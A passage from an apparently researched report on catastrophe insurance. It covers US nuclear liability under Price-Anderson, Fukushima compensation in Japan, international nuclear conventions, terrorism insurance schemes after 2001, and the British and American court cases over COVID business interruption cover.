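Inflation reduced the protection that victims had during the first 25 years. In 2019 dollars, the cap was worth about $5 billion in 1957 and $1.5 billion in 1982. Private cover also fell slightly in real terms, from $518 million in 1960, when the policy limit was $60 million, to $469 million in 2017, when it was $450 million. Over that time, as Trout notes, insurers became confident enough to pass less of the risk to reinsurers, but they did not offer more cover in real terms. Nearly all the growth in total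 cover came from reactor owners' promises to help pay for one another's accidents.

Congress last renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 2024, for 40 years, to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted a ten-year renewal instead of the usual twenty because companies were about to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

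### One accident through the layers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current amounts. If one reactor releases radiation and the public's valid claims come to $10 billion, American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the pool pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million for each reactor, including the one that had the accident. A company with ten reactors therefore owes $1 billion. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they would take just over four years to pay, and some victims might have to wait.

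The regulator's draft report also collects estimates of the most extreme accident at various plants from the owners' risk studies. The estimated economic cost outside the plant ranges from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top of that range, each owner would pay $165.9 million per reactor over about seven years, which is the full $158 million plus the surcharge. These payments and the private policy would provide $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about the remaining $40.5 billion.

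The president would have to send Congress a damage estimate, a compensation plan and suggestions for raising the money. Since 1988 the stated goal has been "full and prompt compensation", but the law doesn't name a source of funds, and Congress has committed only to deciding whether more relief is necessary. The 1957 guarantee was much smaller but legally binding.

If several reactors at one site fail together, the owners in the pool owe a separate levy for each failed reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, would be capped at $47.8 billion. The owners would then owe almost $500 million for every reactor they have in the pool.

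Reactor owners don't set aside money for the pooled layer in advance, so they avoid the cost of holding capital that made the coastal houses so expensive to insure. An insurer promising $15 billion would need to have most of it ready every year. At the earlier example's 8% return on capital, that would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or $12.6 million per reactor, compared with an average premium of about $1.1 million for the private policy at a single-reactor site. Without that reserve, victims depend on the owners being able to pay after an accident.

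Reactor owners might have trouble paying the levy. When the regulator's consultants tested the owners' finances, they concluded that the companies could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor a year, and that some would struggle to pay more. By May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had stopped operating. If American reactors also shut down after an accident, their owners would lose the revenue they needed to pay the levy.

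Small reactors still rely on the federal guarantee. Those under 100 megawatts are not part of the pooled layer, and their total liability is capped at the original $560 million. A plant designed by the company NuScale, with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, would need only a single policy of at most $74 million, and the government would pay any further claims up to the $560 million cap. For universities with research reactors, the government pays claims above $250,000, up to $500 million.

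### Three Mile Island

The only serious test of the scheme came on 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance adjusters were already giving out money when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked for any unused money back, and people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

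The insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. This was about half of the $140 million private policy then in force, so nobody had to use the pooled layer, and nobody has used it since. The payments show that a specialist pool can handle claims quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how the scheme would cope with a large release, because the accident had no detectable health effects on the public.

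Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, almost 14 times as much as the claims and legal costs. The regulator worried that other owners might be unable to pay for such work, and now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the firms it insures.

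NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Owners have good reason to accept such interference, since an accident at a badly run plant would cost all of them money and reduce public trust in them.

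### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan chose a stricter rule in a 1961 law, which makes a reactor's operator liable without limit for the damage the reactor causes, even if the operator is not at fault. In 2011 the operator of a large site also had to hold ¥120 billion of insurance or other security, about $1.5 billion at the time. The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi plant.

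Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the ¥120 billion came from a government indemnity that TEPCO had bought. It covered only a small part of the damage. The consultants for the American regulator put the total above $200 billion, and the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public. TEPCO owed more than it could pay, but bankruptcy would have endangered both the victims' claims and Tokyo's electricity supply.

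In September 2011 the government set up a public corporation to lend TEPCO money for compensation. The state raised the money by issuing bonds, and TEPCO has to repay the principal over several decades. Japan's other nuclear operators also contribute, although they were not involved in the accident, and utilities recover part of the cost from their customers. In 2012 the state put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took a majority of the voting rights. By December 2023, the official estimate of the total cost was ¥23.4 trillion, roughly $160 billion, including ¥9.2 trillion in compensation.

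Unlimited liability still made a difference, because TEPCO remains responsible for the compensation and must pay it from future profits, while an American owner would owe the public no more than $165.9 million per reactor. But the state initially provided most of the money for victims. Much like the United States, Japan ended up with a levy on other reactor owners and a public guarantee, but it had to arrange them during the emergency.

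Japanese institutions are now wary of American liability too. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, July 2026), a campaign site's summary of a Financial Times report, described a dispute over financing small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Japan's lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown there. American officials had assured them that they would not, but had not made the promise legally binding, which could take months or years. Price-Anderson cover extends to anyone legally liable, so on paper the lenders already have some protection, but they apparently want more certainty.

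### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Radiation can cross borders, so governments also agreed on common rules. Western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to countries worldwide, followed in 1963. Both drew on the Price-Anderson Act. They make the operator liable without fault, require it to hold insurance, and generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Under the conventions, victims can usually sue only the operator, whereas American law also lets them sue a supplier, although the operator's cover pays.

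The Paris Convention originally set a normal maximum liability of 15 million special drawing rights, a unit based on a basket of currencies and worth roughly $20 million at recent exchange rates. The Vienna Convention originally allowed countries to limit liability to as little as $5 million at the 1963 value of the dollar. Later amendments raised the Vienna minimum to 300 million special drawing rights, about $400 million, for countries that accepted them. Since 2022, the amended Paris Convention has made operators liable for at least €700 million. A supplementary agreement adds public money from the country concerned and from the other members, bringing the total to €1.5 billion. That total is less than 3% of the compensation that Japan expects to pay for the Fukushima accident.

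The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it did not compensate farmers in Western Europe whose produce was contaminated, though some of their own governments did. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, came into force in 2015. It would add about $57 million to the money available after an American accident, which is about a third of 1% of the domestic cap.

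### What the premiums implied

A premium reflects how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. If American Nuclear Insurers charges a site about $1.1 million a year for a $500 million policy, the site's premiums would take about 455 years to add up to one full payout. Part of the premium must cover smaller claims, expenses and a return on capital, so the insurers presumably expect full payouts at each site to be much rarer than one every 455 years.

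According to Trout, Chernick and colleagues calculated in 1981 from actual premiums that insurers were assuming about one accident with serious core damage per 400 years of reactor operation. The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study commissioned by the government, put the rate at one per 20,000 years, 50 times lower. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as evidence that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

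This gives some support to the view that insurers can price rare disasters. But the study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers had already seen an accident that Rasmussen's team had not. Insurers also charge extra when they are uncertain, which makes the implied probability higher than their real estimate. The worldwide record now favours neither number. Five large power reactors have suffered core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, although the chance has probably fallen as designs and training improved. The regulator's 2021 draft puts the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that refers to all 94 American reactors then operating, it is about one in 19,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's figure.

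Insurers seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with the industry institute's safety index, which is normally private. But the insurers have only had to price losses up to their own limit, so they have never priced the part of an accident that exceeds $16.3 billion.

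Statistical studies suggest that this part is large. Chen and Wang's survey, discussed earlier, gave a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) compiled cost estimates for about 175 accidents and incidents. It found that after Three Mile Island the typical event became cheaper but the tail became heavier, with an index of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other events combined.

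With an index of 0.6, about a quarter of the accidents that exceeded the American cap of $16.3 billion would cost more than ten times the cap. If no accident could cost more than $1 trillion, about four-fifths of the expected cost would still lie above the cap. These figures are rough because the data include damage to the plants and come from many kinds of reactor. The estimate of the tail also depends heavily on two events, one of them at a Soviet reactor without the containment building that Western designs have. Even so, it is hard to be confident that the industry's layers of coverage would pay for most of the risk.

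### The dispute over the cap

An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two planned reactor sites in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court. In 1977 a federal judge ruled it unconstitutional. He thought it could deprive victims of property without due process and encourage carelessness, and that it unfairly made the neighbours bear costs for the benefit of society as a whole. In June 1978 the Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*.

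The residents could sue only if the Act had led to the reactors being built. The justices accepted the judge's finding that the company would probably not have built them without it. Chief Justice Burger then treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which a court should uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He thought it rational for Congress to remove an obstacle to private nuclear power when experts considered an accident with damage above the cap extremely unlikely.

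Burger also judged that the Act gave residents a fair substitute for the right to sue for all their losses, since a utility might have run out of money early on. In exchange, they got a guaranteed fund, simpler claims and a commitment by Congress to take whatever action it considered necessary after a disaster that exceeded the fund. To the objection that the cap would encourage carelessness, he replied that it did not weaken the licensing process and that a utility would itself suffer perhaps the largest damages in an accident.

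The bargain looked reasonable when the alternative was a bankrupt utility. However, the Court only had to decide whether Congress could rationally have chosen $560 million, not whether it was the right amount. The finding that utilities would not have built reactors without the Act relied partly on testimony from an industry that benefited from it. Critics have long pointed out that companies told the public a catastrophic accident was almost impossible while telling Congress they could not risk being liable for one.

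Opponents of the Act call the cap a hidden subsidy, because a reactor owner doesn't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Economists' estimates of the subsidy differ widely. In 1990, Dubin and Rothwell extrapolated from premiums for smaller losses and inferred a subsidy of about $22 million per reactor-year after the 1988 reforms. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

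The disagreement is mostly about how often a very large accident happens. If an accident causing $200 billion of damage happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected damage above the cap is about $1.8 million per reactor-year. If it happens once in 10,000, the figure is about $18 million. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between those probabilities.

The size of the subsidy also depends on who would otherwise bear the risk. If private investors had to keep the missing $184 billion ready to cover all 95 reactors, at the same 8% a year, it would cost about $155 million per reactor annually, before any claims. The state can borrow after an accident, so it carries the same risk for little more than the expected loss. The subsidy therefore looks modest when measured by its cost to taxpayers, but enormous when measured by what utilities would have to pay for private cover. The high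 cost of private capital supports the defenders' claim that private cover on that scale would not exist. But it doesn't justify giving utilities public cover for free, since the government could charge them a fee based on the expected loss.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. An owner already has strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, because the owner would lose the reactor and its future income and could face an expensive cleanup, as at Three Mile Island. Those losses are much the same whether the wind carries the radiation out to sea or over a city. The cap is therefore most likely to weaken incentives for measures that mainly protect the neighbours, such as a stronger containment building or a more remote site, so regulators have to require those measures directly.

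Trout defends a high liability cap with compulsory insurance, since bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make anyone more careful. He has proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers. His argument only partly fits the American scheme, because the nuclear cap is far below $200 billion and insurers cover only $500 million of it. The other plant owners pay nearly all the rest, in equal shares that do not depend on how safely each runs its plants.

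## Terrorism after 11 September 2001

Insurers limited their exposure to nuclear accidents before the first commercial reactor opened in the United States, but they did not do the same for terrorism. Until 2001, ordinary American commercial policies covered terrorist attacks at no extra charge because nothing in the policies excluded them.

### The loss and the withdrawal

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $80 billion of damage in 2001 dollars, of which insurers paid about $32.5 billion. Trout describes the attacks as the costliest event in the history of insurance up to then. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts the insured loss at about $60 billion in current dollars. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the insured loss, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*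 (2026).

The crashes of four hijacked planes led to claims for buildings, aircraft, lost business, injured workers and lives. Underwriters had priced these policies separately, although one attack could trigger all of them. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders that the reinsurer had based its prices on past losses instead of on how much it could lose. It was also unclear how much insurers owed. The World Trade Center's leaseholder had $3.55 billion of cover per "occurrence", and he and his insurers spent years in court over whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one occurrence or two. They settled in 2007 for $4.55 billion in total.

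Trout classes the attacks as an "unknown unknown", a risk that insurers had not considered at all. That fairly describes their scale, but American insurers had had some warning. A truck bomb damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, and reinsurers had stopped covering terrorism in Britain after an attack in 1992. American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

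Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, and many expired at the end of 2001. Reinsurers excluded terrorism from the new ones, which left insurers with a risk they had previously passed on. Insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too, and by early 2002 most states had agreed.

Buyers who still wanted cover paid far more for it. O'Hare Airport in Chicago had paid about $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it paid about $6.9 million for $150 million, a more than 275-fold rise in the ratio of premium to cover. One full claim would have used up 6,000 years of premiums at the old price and about 22 at the new one. No insurer had the data to justify either price. An airport was also an unusually exposed customer, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that property premiums rose by only 5%.

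Aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cap third-party cover for war and terrorism at $50 million. Airlines' loans and leases required much more, so governments in the United States and Europe insured the rest within about two weeks. Congress limited the liability of the airlines whose planes were hijacked to the amount of their insurance, and created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead.

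### Whether missing cover slowed the economy

Banks usually require the owner of a large building to insure it against terrorism, so a developer who cannot buy cover may not be able to borrow. The most quoted evidence of this problem comes from the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for the property industry. Its *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* cites a Roundtable survey in which missing cover stalled or ended more than $15 billion of property deals in the 14 months before Congress acted. It also cites a White House Council of Economic Advisers estimate that deferred construction led to the loss of 300,000 jobs.

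Neither figure is strong evidence of a large effect on the economy. The survey came from an industry that wanted federal support, and a stalled deal may go ahead later. The job estimate equals about 0.2% of American employment at the time. The country had also been in recession since March 2001, and demand for offices was falling after many internet companies collapsed, so some of these projects would have stopped anyway.

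Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, treat the insurers' retreat as a secondary cause of the damage. They put the total cost at around $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which only $56 billion was direct loss of life and property, and attribute most of the total to fear that changed how consumers behaved. They also write that unmet loan conditions grounded commercial aviation. But the government closed American airspace in the week of the attacks for security reasons, and governments replaced the missing insurance before its absence could cause a lasting shutdown.

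In 2004, the economists Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei tested indirectly whether the withdrawal of terrorism cover had slowed the economy, using share prices around 13 events leading up to the federal insurance law of November 2002. If missing cover had been holding back construction firms, banks and property companies, their shares should have risen as the law became more likely. They mostly fell. Possible reasons are that the law hindered better private solutions or that investors expected less federal aid after a future attack. Share prices only reflect what investors expected, but the result is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. The withdrawal clearly delayed some projects, but the evidence that it slowed the whole economy is weak.

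### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made the federal government a reinsurer for three years. Congress hoped that insurers would use the time to collect data and build enough capacity to cover terrorism themselves. The government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay in terrorism claims and charges no premium in advance. The law applies only to commercial property and casualty insurance, not to homeowners', life or health policies.

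In return, insurers must offer commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, so an insurer that excludes nuclear or biological contamination from a policy can usually exclude it for terrorism as well. Customers may refuse the cover, as the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner explains. The Congressional Research Service points out that nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks are the most likely to cause very large losses, so the programme may not fully cover the worst cases. In insurance for workplace injuries, however, state law forbids insurers to exclude terrorism or limit what they pay.

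Suppose a truck bomb destroys part of a business district and causes $30 billion of insured losses. Five insurers hold all the policies, and each loses $6 billion. Each earned $10 billion in premiums the year before on the types of insurance the programme covers. With the latest published figures, the law would work as follows.

1. The insurers pay their customers' claims. Owners who refused terrorism cover generally get nothing.
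2. The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and certifies the event as an act of terrorism. A single attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses to qualify.
3. Certified losses for the year must exceed $200 million before the government pays anything.
4. Each insurer bears a deductible of 20% of its eligible premiums, which is $2 billion.
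5. The government pays 80% of each insurer's remaining $4 billion, which is $3.2 billion. The insurer bears the other $0.8 billion.

The insurers have paid $14 billion and the government $16 billion. The government must then recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. The law sets the amount that the private sector should ultimately bear, which for 2025 was the smaller of about $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. Here it is the total loss of $30 billion, so the insurers have paid $16 billion less than that amount. The surcharge must raise 140% of the shortfall, or $22.4 billion. Spread over three years, that is about 2.3% of the $327 billion that businesses pay each year in eligible premiums. Businesses that had refused terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too.

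Bigger losses leave the government with a larger share of the cost. If the same five insurers lost $100 billion, they would pay $28 billion and the government $72 billion. The mandatory surcharge would recover about $35 billion of the government's payment. The Treasury Secretary could choose to recover the rest, but at no more than 3% of premiums a year. The programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything.

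How much the government pays also depends on how many insurers share the loss. All insurers' deductibles together total about $65 billion, more than the inflation-adjusted insured cost of the 2001 attacks. If losses on that scale fell on every insurer in proportion to its premiums, the government would pay nothing. The federal layer therefore mainly protects against losses concentrated on a few companies.

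No attack, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, has met all the conditions. The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the law, and the programme has never paid out.

Congress created the federal terrorism insurance programme for three years and has extended it four times. It now expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted by 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. The House bill would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029 and require the Treasury to give notice during certification. The Senate bill would only extend the programme. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reported that the chambers would have to compromise or adopt one version. They had done neither by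 9 October.

### Britain, France and Germany

British insurers had faced the same problem nine years earlier. In April 1992 an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism on the British mainland. The following year insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Member insurers must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asks for it, and customers who buy it must generally insure all their properties, not just those in central London. For most of Pool Re's history, its rates depended on location. If its fund runs out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. It has paid hundreds of millions of pounds in claims, mostly for IRA bombs in the 1990s, and has never had to borrow from the Treasury.

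France has required property policies to include terrorism cover since 1986. French insurers therefore couldn't exclude terrorism after September 2001, and could avoid the risk only by refusing to insure large buildings. To prevent this, insurers and the government created GAREAT, a pool for large commercial risks, which began operating in 2002. A state-owned reinsurer covers all losses above the pool's private layers. GAREAT originally charged between 6% and 18% of the ordinary property premium, depending on the insured value but not on the location.

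Germany chose a voluntary scheme. Extremus, a specialist company that German insurers and reinsurers founded in 2002, sells terrorism cover to businesses with more than €25 million of insured property. The state pays after the private layers are exhausted, but only up to a ceiling. For most of the company's history, total cover was about €10 billion a year.

| Scheme | Must businesses buy the cover? | Price of the state's guarantee | Who bears losses above the top layer? |
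|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | No, but insurers must offer it | Free in advance, surcharge afterwards | Policyholders, above $100 billion a year |
| Pool Re, 1993 | No, but members must offer it | Pool Re pays the Treasury | The British state, through loans without limit |
| GAREAT, 2002 | Yes, with any property policy | The pool pays the state's reinsurer | The French state, without limit |
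| Extremus, 2002 | No | Extremus pays the state | Policyholders, above a ceiling |

France avoided adverse selection by making terrorism cover compulsory, so the owner of a rural warehouse pays into the same pool as the owner of a Paris skyscraper, and in effect subsidises them. In Germany, cover from Extremus was voluntary and had no free state guarantee behind it. In its early years Extremus had about a thousand customers, although tens of thousands of companies were large enough to qualify. Many firms probably thought an attack on them was unlikely, or expected the state to help.

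### Take-up, premiums and crowding out

American demand grew much faster. The broker Marsh found that 27% of its larger clients bought terrorism cover in 2003 and almost 60% in 2005. Current estimates range from 60% to 80%, depending on the measure, though the U.S. Treasury has recently seen a slight decline. Terrorism premiums have stayed between 1% and 2% of total premiums for eligible policies. Insurers provide 30% to 35% of the cover without a specific charge, so part of the market has returned to its practice before 2001, but now with a federal guarantee.

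Insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, more than the inflation-adjusted insured cost of the 2001 attacks. That doesn't prove that they overcharged, because premiums averaging $3.2 billion a year would take almost 19 years to cover one attack on that scale, before expenses or return on capital, and nobody knows whether such attacks happen more or less than once in that time.

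Risk Management Solutions, which modelled hurricanes, and two competitors released terrorism models within about a year of the attacks. These models estimate fairly well the damage a given bomb would do to a given street, so an insurer can limit the total value it covers near a likely target. They are much less reliable on how often attacks will happen, and rely heavily on the judgement of former intelligence officers and other experts. Trout reports that underwriters are very unsure of the models but prefer them to nothing, and cites evidence that insurers at least charge different sectors different prices. The Treasury now asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The attack was set in Newark in 2025 and in Ashburn in 2026, when the exercise also included cyber losses.

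Private capacity has grown, but the Congressional Research Service finds little sign of the long-term private solution that Congress wanted in 2002. The federal programme may be part of the reason. Reinsurers have to charge for the capital behind a large layer of cover, so they cannot compete with a government that provides it free. They mostly sell cover for the deductibles and the 20% share that insurers keep.

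The history of the programme gives this view some support. In 2003 an insurer's deductible was only 7% of its premiums, and the government paid 90% of the loss above it. Congress raised the deductible to 20% by 2007 and reduced the federal share to 80% by 2020, and terrorism cover remained widely available. Some of the original federal layer was probably unnecessary, at least once insurers had recovered from 2001. The change doesn't show that private companies could replace the rest. According to the U.S. Treasury, nobody has identified any feature of the programme that discourages insurers from offering cover, but the programme could be increasing sales of insurance while reducing sales of private reinsurance.

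The programme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, too short a time to test what would happen without it. The property lobby group NAR (2026) claims that private insurers have stopped offering cover or sharply raised prices whenever the programme lapsed or seemed likely to. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* predicts some instability if the programme ended but calls the market's reaction unclear. About a quarter of stand-alone terrorism policies in 2025 were outside the programme, so insurers can sell some cover without federal help.

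A free guarantee could also make policyholders less careful. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The surcharge after an attack doesn't correct this, because its size doesn't depend on what each policyholder did to protect its building. Insurers still have a reason to encourage security, since they bear the first and often the largest part of a loss. This incentive is weakest for the extreme losses that would mostly fall on the government.

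### Adversaries who adapt

Terrorists can change their target when one is protected, whereas fitting storm shutters to one house does not send a hurricane to the house next door. The economists Enders and Sandler found in a 1993 study that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking rose.

Suppose a group has a 2% yearly chance of attacking one of two towers, each worth $1 billion, and is equally likely to choose either. Half of the attacks would succeed and destroy the building, so each tower's expected loss is $5 million a year. The owner of the first tower installs barriers that reduce the chance of success there to 20%, and the group switches to the second. The first owner's expected loss falls to zero, and the second owner's rises to $10 million, although nothing about the second tower has changed. An insurer that covers both has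 the same expected loss as before. If it covers only the second, its expected loss has doubled because of a decision by an owner it does not insure, and its claims records would not show the change.

If the second owner also installs barriers, each tower's expected loss falls to $2 million. But if the barriers cost $4 million a year, each owner's total cost is $6 million, more than the original $5 million. Neither owner can safely remove the barriers alone, because the group would then attack the unprotected tower. Premiums that accurately reflected each building's security would encourage both owners to install barriers despite the higher total cost, while a flat premium like GAREAT's would not.

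The economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani argued in 2005 that governments may subsidise terrorism insurance partly because one target's precautions can push attackers towards others. On this argument, moral hazard can be useful, because insured owners have less reason to take precautions that divert attacks. This applies only to security that moves attacks elsewhere. If the barriers cost $2 million a year, both owners would be better off installing them, and measures that lead to the group's arrest protect every building at once.

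Attackers can also violate the assumption that losses are independent, because they can strike several places on the same day, as they did in 2001, and may prefer targets where one success would cause the greatest damage. Modellers have tried to allow for this with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, by assuming that attackers weigh each target's value against its security. This improves estimates of where an attack might happen, but not of how many groups want to attack, what they can do, or when a new tactic will make old precautions useless.

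The best evidence about terrorist threats is often secret. Intelligence agencies know more about active plots than any underwriter, but they cannot publish what they know without warning the plotters. Government decisions also change the probability of an attack. Policing, surveillance and even pre-emptive war can disrupt a plot, while foreign policy may give a group new reasons to strike. Private insurers have to price the consequences of these decisions without controlling them, which is a reason for the state to carry part of the risk even when insurers have enough capital.

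## Pandemic closures and business interruption cover

In the spring of 2020, governments in most large economies ordered many businesses, including restaurants, shops, theatres and hotels, to close for weeks or months to slow the spread of COVID-19. Many owners had business interruption cover, which replaces income lost while a business cannot operate, but insurers refused most of their claims.

### What the cover pays for

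Suppose a restaurant sells £600,000 of meals a year and spends £200,000 on ingredients. A kitchen fire closes it for three months. Its property policy pays for the new kitchen, but the owner still owes rent and wages. Business interruption cover, usually added to the property policy, pays the £150,000 of lost sales minus the £50,000 saved on ingredients. The cover stops paying when the restaurant has recovered, or after a fixed period such as a year.

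Business interruption insurance usually pays only if physical damage caused the interruption. An adjuster can inspect a burnt kitchen and estimate how long repairs should take. Without the damage requirement, an owner could close a failing restaurant and claim for the lost sales, or claim for a recession that hurt every restaurant at once. American policies often include "civil authority" cover for businesses closed by government order, but this too usually requires damage to nearby property, as when police seal off a street because a damaged building may collapse.

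The requirement also keeps losses independent. If an insurer covers 10,000 such restaurants, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a fire that costs it £100,000 in income, the insurer expects to pay £10 million a year. An order that closes all of them for three months would cost £1 billion, equal to 100 years of expected fire claims.

### The British test case

In Britain, the dispute was over policies that covered more than property damage. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, found that most small firms were covered only for interruption following property damage. But some policies also had "disease clauses", which covered interruption from infectious diseases, or "prevention of access clauses", which covered closures by a public authority. About 370,000 policyholders had policies that might be affected, in 700 versions from 60 insurers. To avoid thousands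 of separate lawsuits, the FCA and eight insurers agreed to put 21 representative policy types before the courts, and the FCA argued the policyholders' side.

A typical disease clause covered losses resulting from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The government decides which diseases are notifiable, meaning that doctors must report them to the authorities, and it added COVID-19 to the list on 5 March 2020. Insurers whose policies referred to the official list instead of naming particular diseases therefore began covering COVID-19 without any change to the contract.

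The insurers' main defence was that local cases of the disease had not caused the policyholders' losses. They argued that the government had closed restaurants across the country because of the national outbreak, and would have closed one in Norwich even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill. On this reading, the clause would cover a small outbreak that led officials to close one town, but not one so widespread that they closed the whole country.

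The Supreme Court rejected the argument on 15 January 2021. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) explains that the majority accepted that the clause covered only the effects of cases inside the radius. But they held that each case in the country was an equally effective cause of the closure, because the government had acted on information about all of them. The judges compared the cases to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary, but everyone helped to cause the fall. A policyholder therefore only had to show that there was at least one case within the radius when the government acted. This was easy in most places, because a radius of 25 miles covers almost 2,000 square miles.

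The court also decided how to measure the loss. Policies contain "trends clauses", which adjust the payment for what the business would have earned anyway. Suppose the closed restaurant would have earned £100,000 without COVID-19, but only £30,000 if it had stayed open during the pandemic, because frightened customers were staying at home. The insurers wanted to pay £30,000, based on what an open restaurant would have earned in the pandemic. The court based the loss on what the restaurant would have earned without COVID-19, so the insurer owed the full £100,000.

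The 2021 judgment overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The insurer had successfully argued that it did not owe for income the hotel would have lost anyway because the surrounding city was wrecked. Lord Hamblen, who had upheld that result as a High Court judge, co-wrote the new judgment. The FCA noted that interruption policies were now more likely to pay after storms and floods that damage a wide area. Insurers that had priced each hotel's losses separately from the city's therefore faced more correlated losses than they had thought.

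The judges decided that, under prevention of access clauses, a government instruction could count as a restriction even if it did not yet have the force of law. This mattered because the prime minister told pubs and restaurants to close on 20 March 2020, a day before regulations required it. In total, the courts found that 14 of the 21 policy types, from six insurers, could provide cover.

Insurers had accepted 43,027 claims by 6 March 2023, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). They had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 of them, an average of about £38,000, and another £295 million towards 1,074 claims that were still unsettled. Those interim payments averaged about £275,000, which suggests the unsettled claims were mostly the largest ones. The figures exclude contracts for large commercial risks, so the total cost to insurers was higher than £1.7 billion.

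### The American suits

American businesses had filed more than 2,300 separate suits by August 2022, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2022), which used a count by the University of Pennsylvania's law school. By the end of February 2022, insurers had won over 95% of 598 rulings in federal courts, according to Claims Journal (2022). In state courts they won over 78% of 194 rulings, according to *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation* by Hinshaw, a law firm that represents insurers.

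Even these figures overstate the policyholders' success, because many of their victories were only refusals to dismiss a case at the start. Farella Braun + Martel's *Texas Case Shows Why Juries Are Well-Suited To COVID Suits* counted 1,199 trial-court rulings, one of which had produced a judgment for the policyholder. A Houston jury decided that Baylor College of Medicine had lost nearly $50 million of income, and the parties then contested the verdict on appeal.

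Most American policies cover "direct physical loss of or damage to property", and judges usually held that a closure order caused neither, because the building was unchanged and cleaning removed the virus from its surfaces. They also pointed out that the policies pay until the owner should have repaired or replaced the property, a time limit that makes little sense when nothing needs repair.

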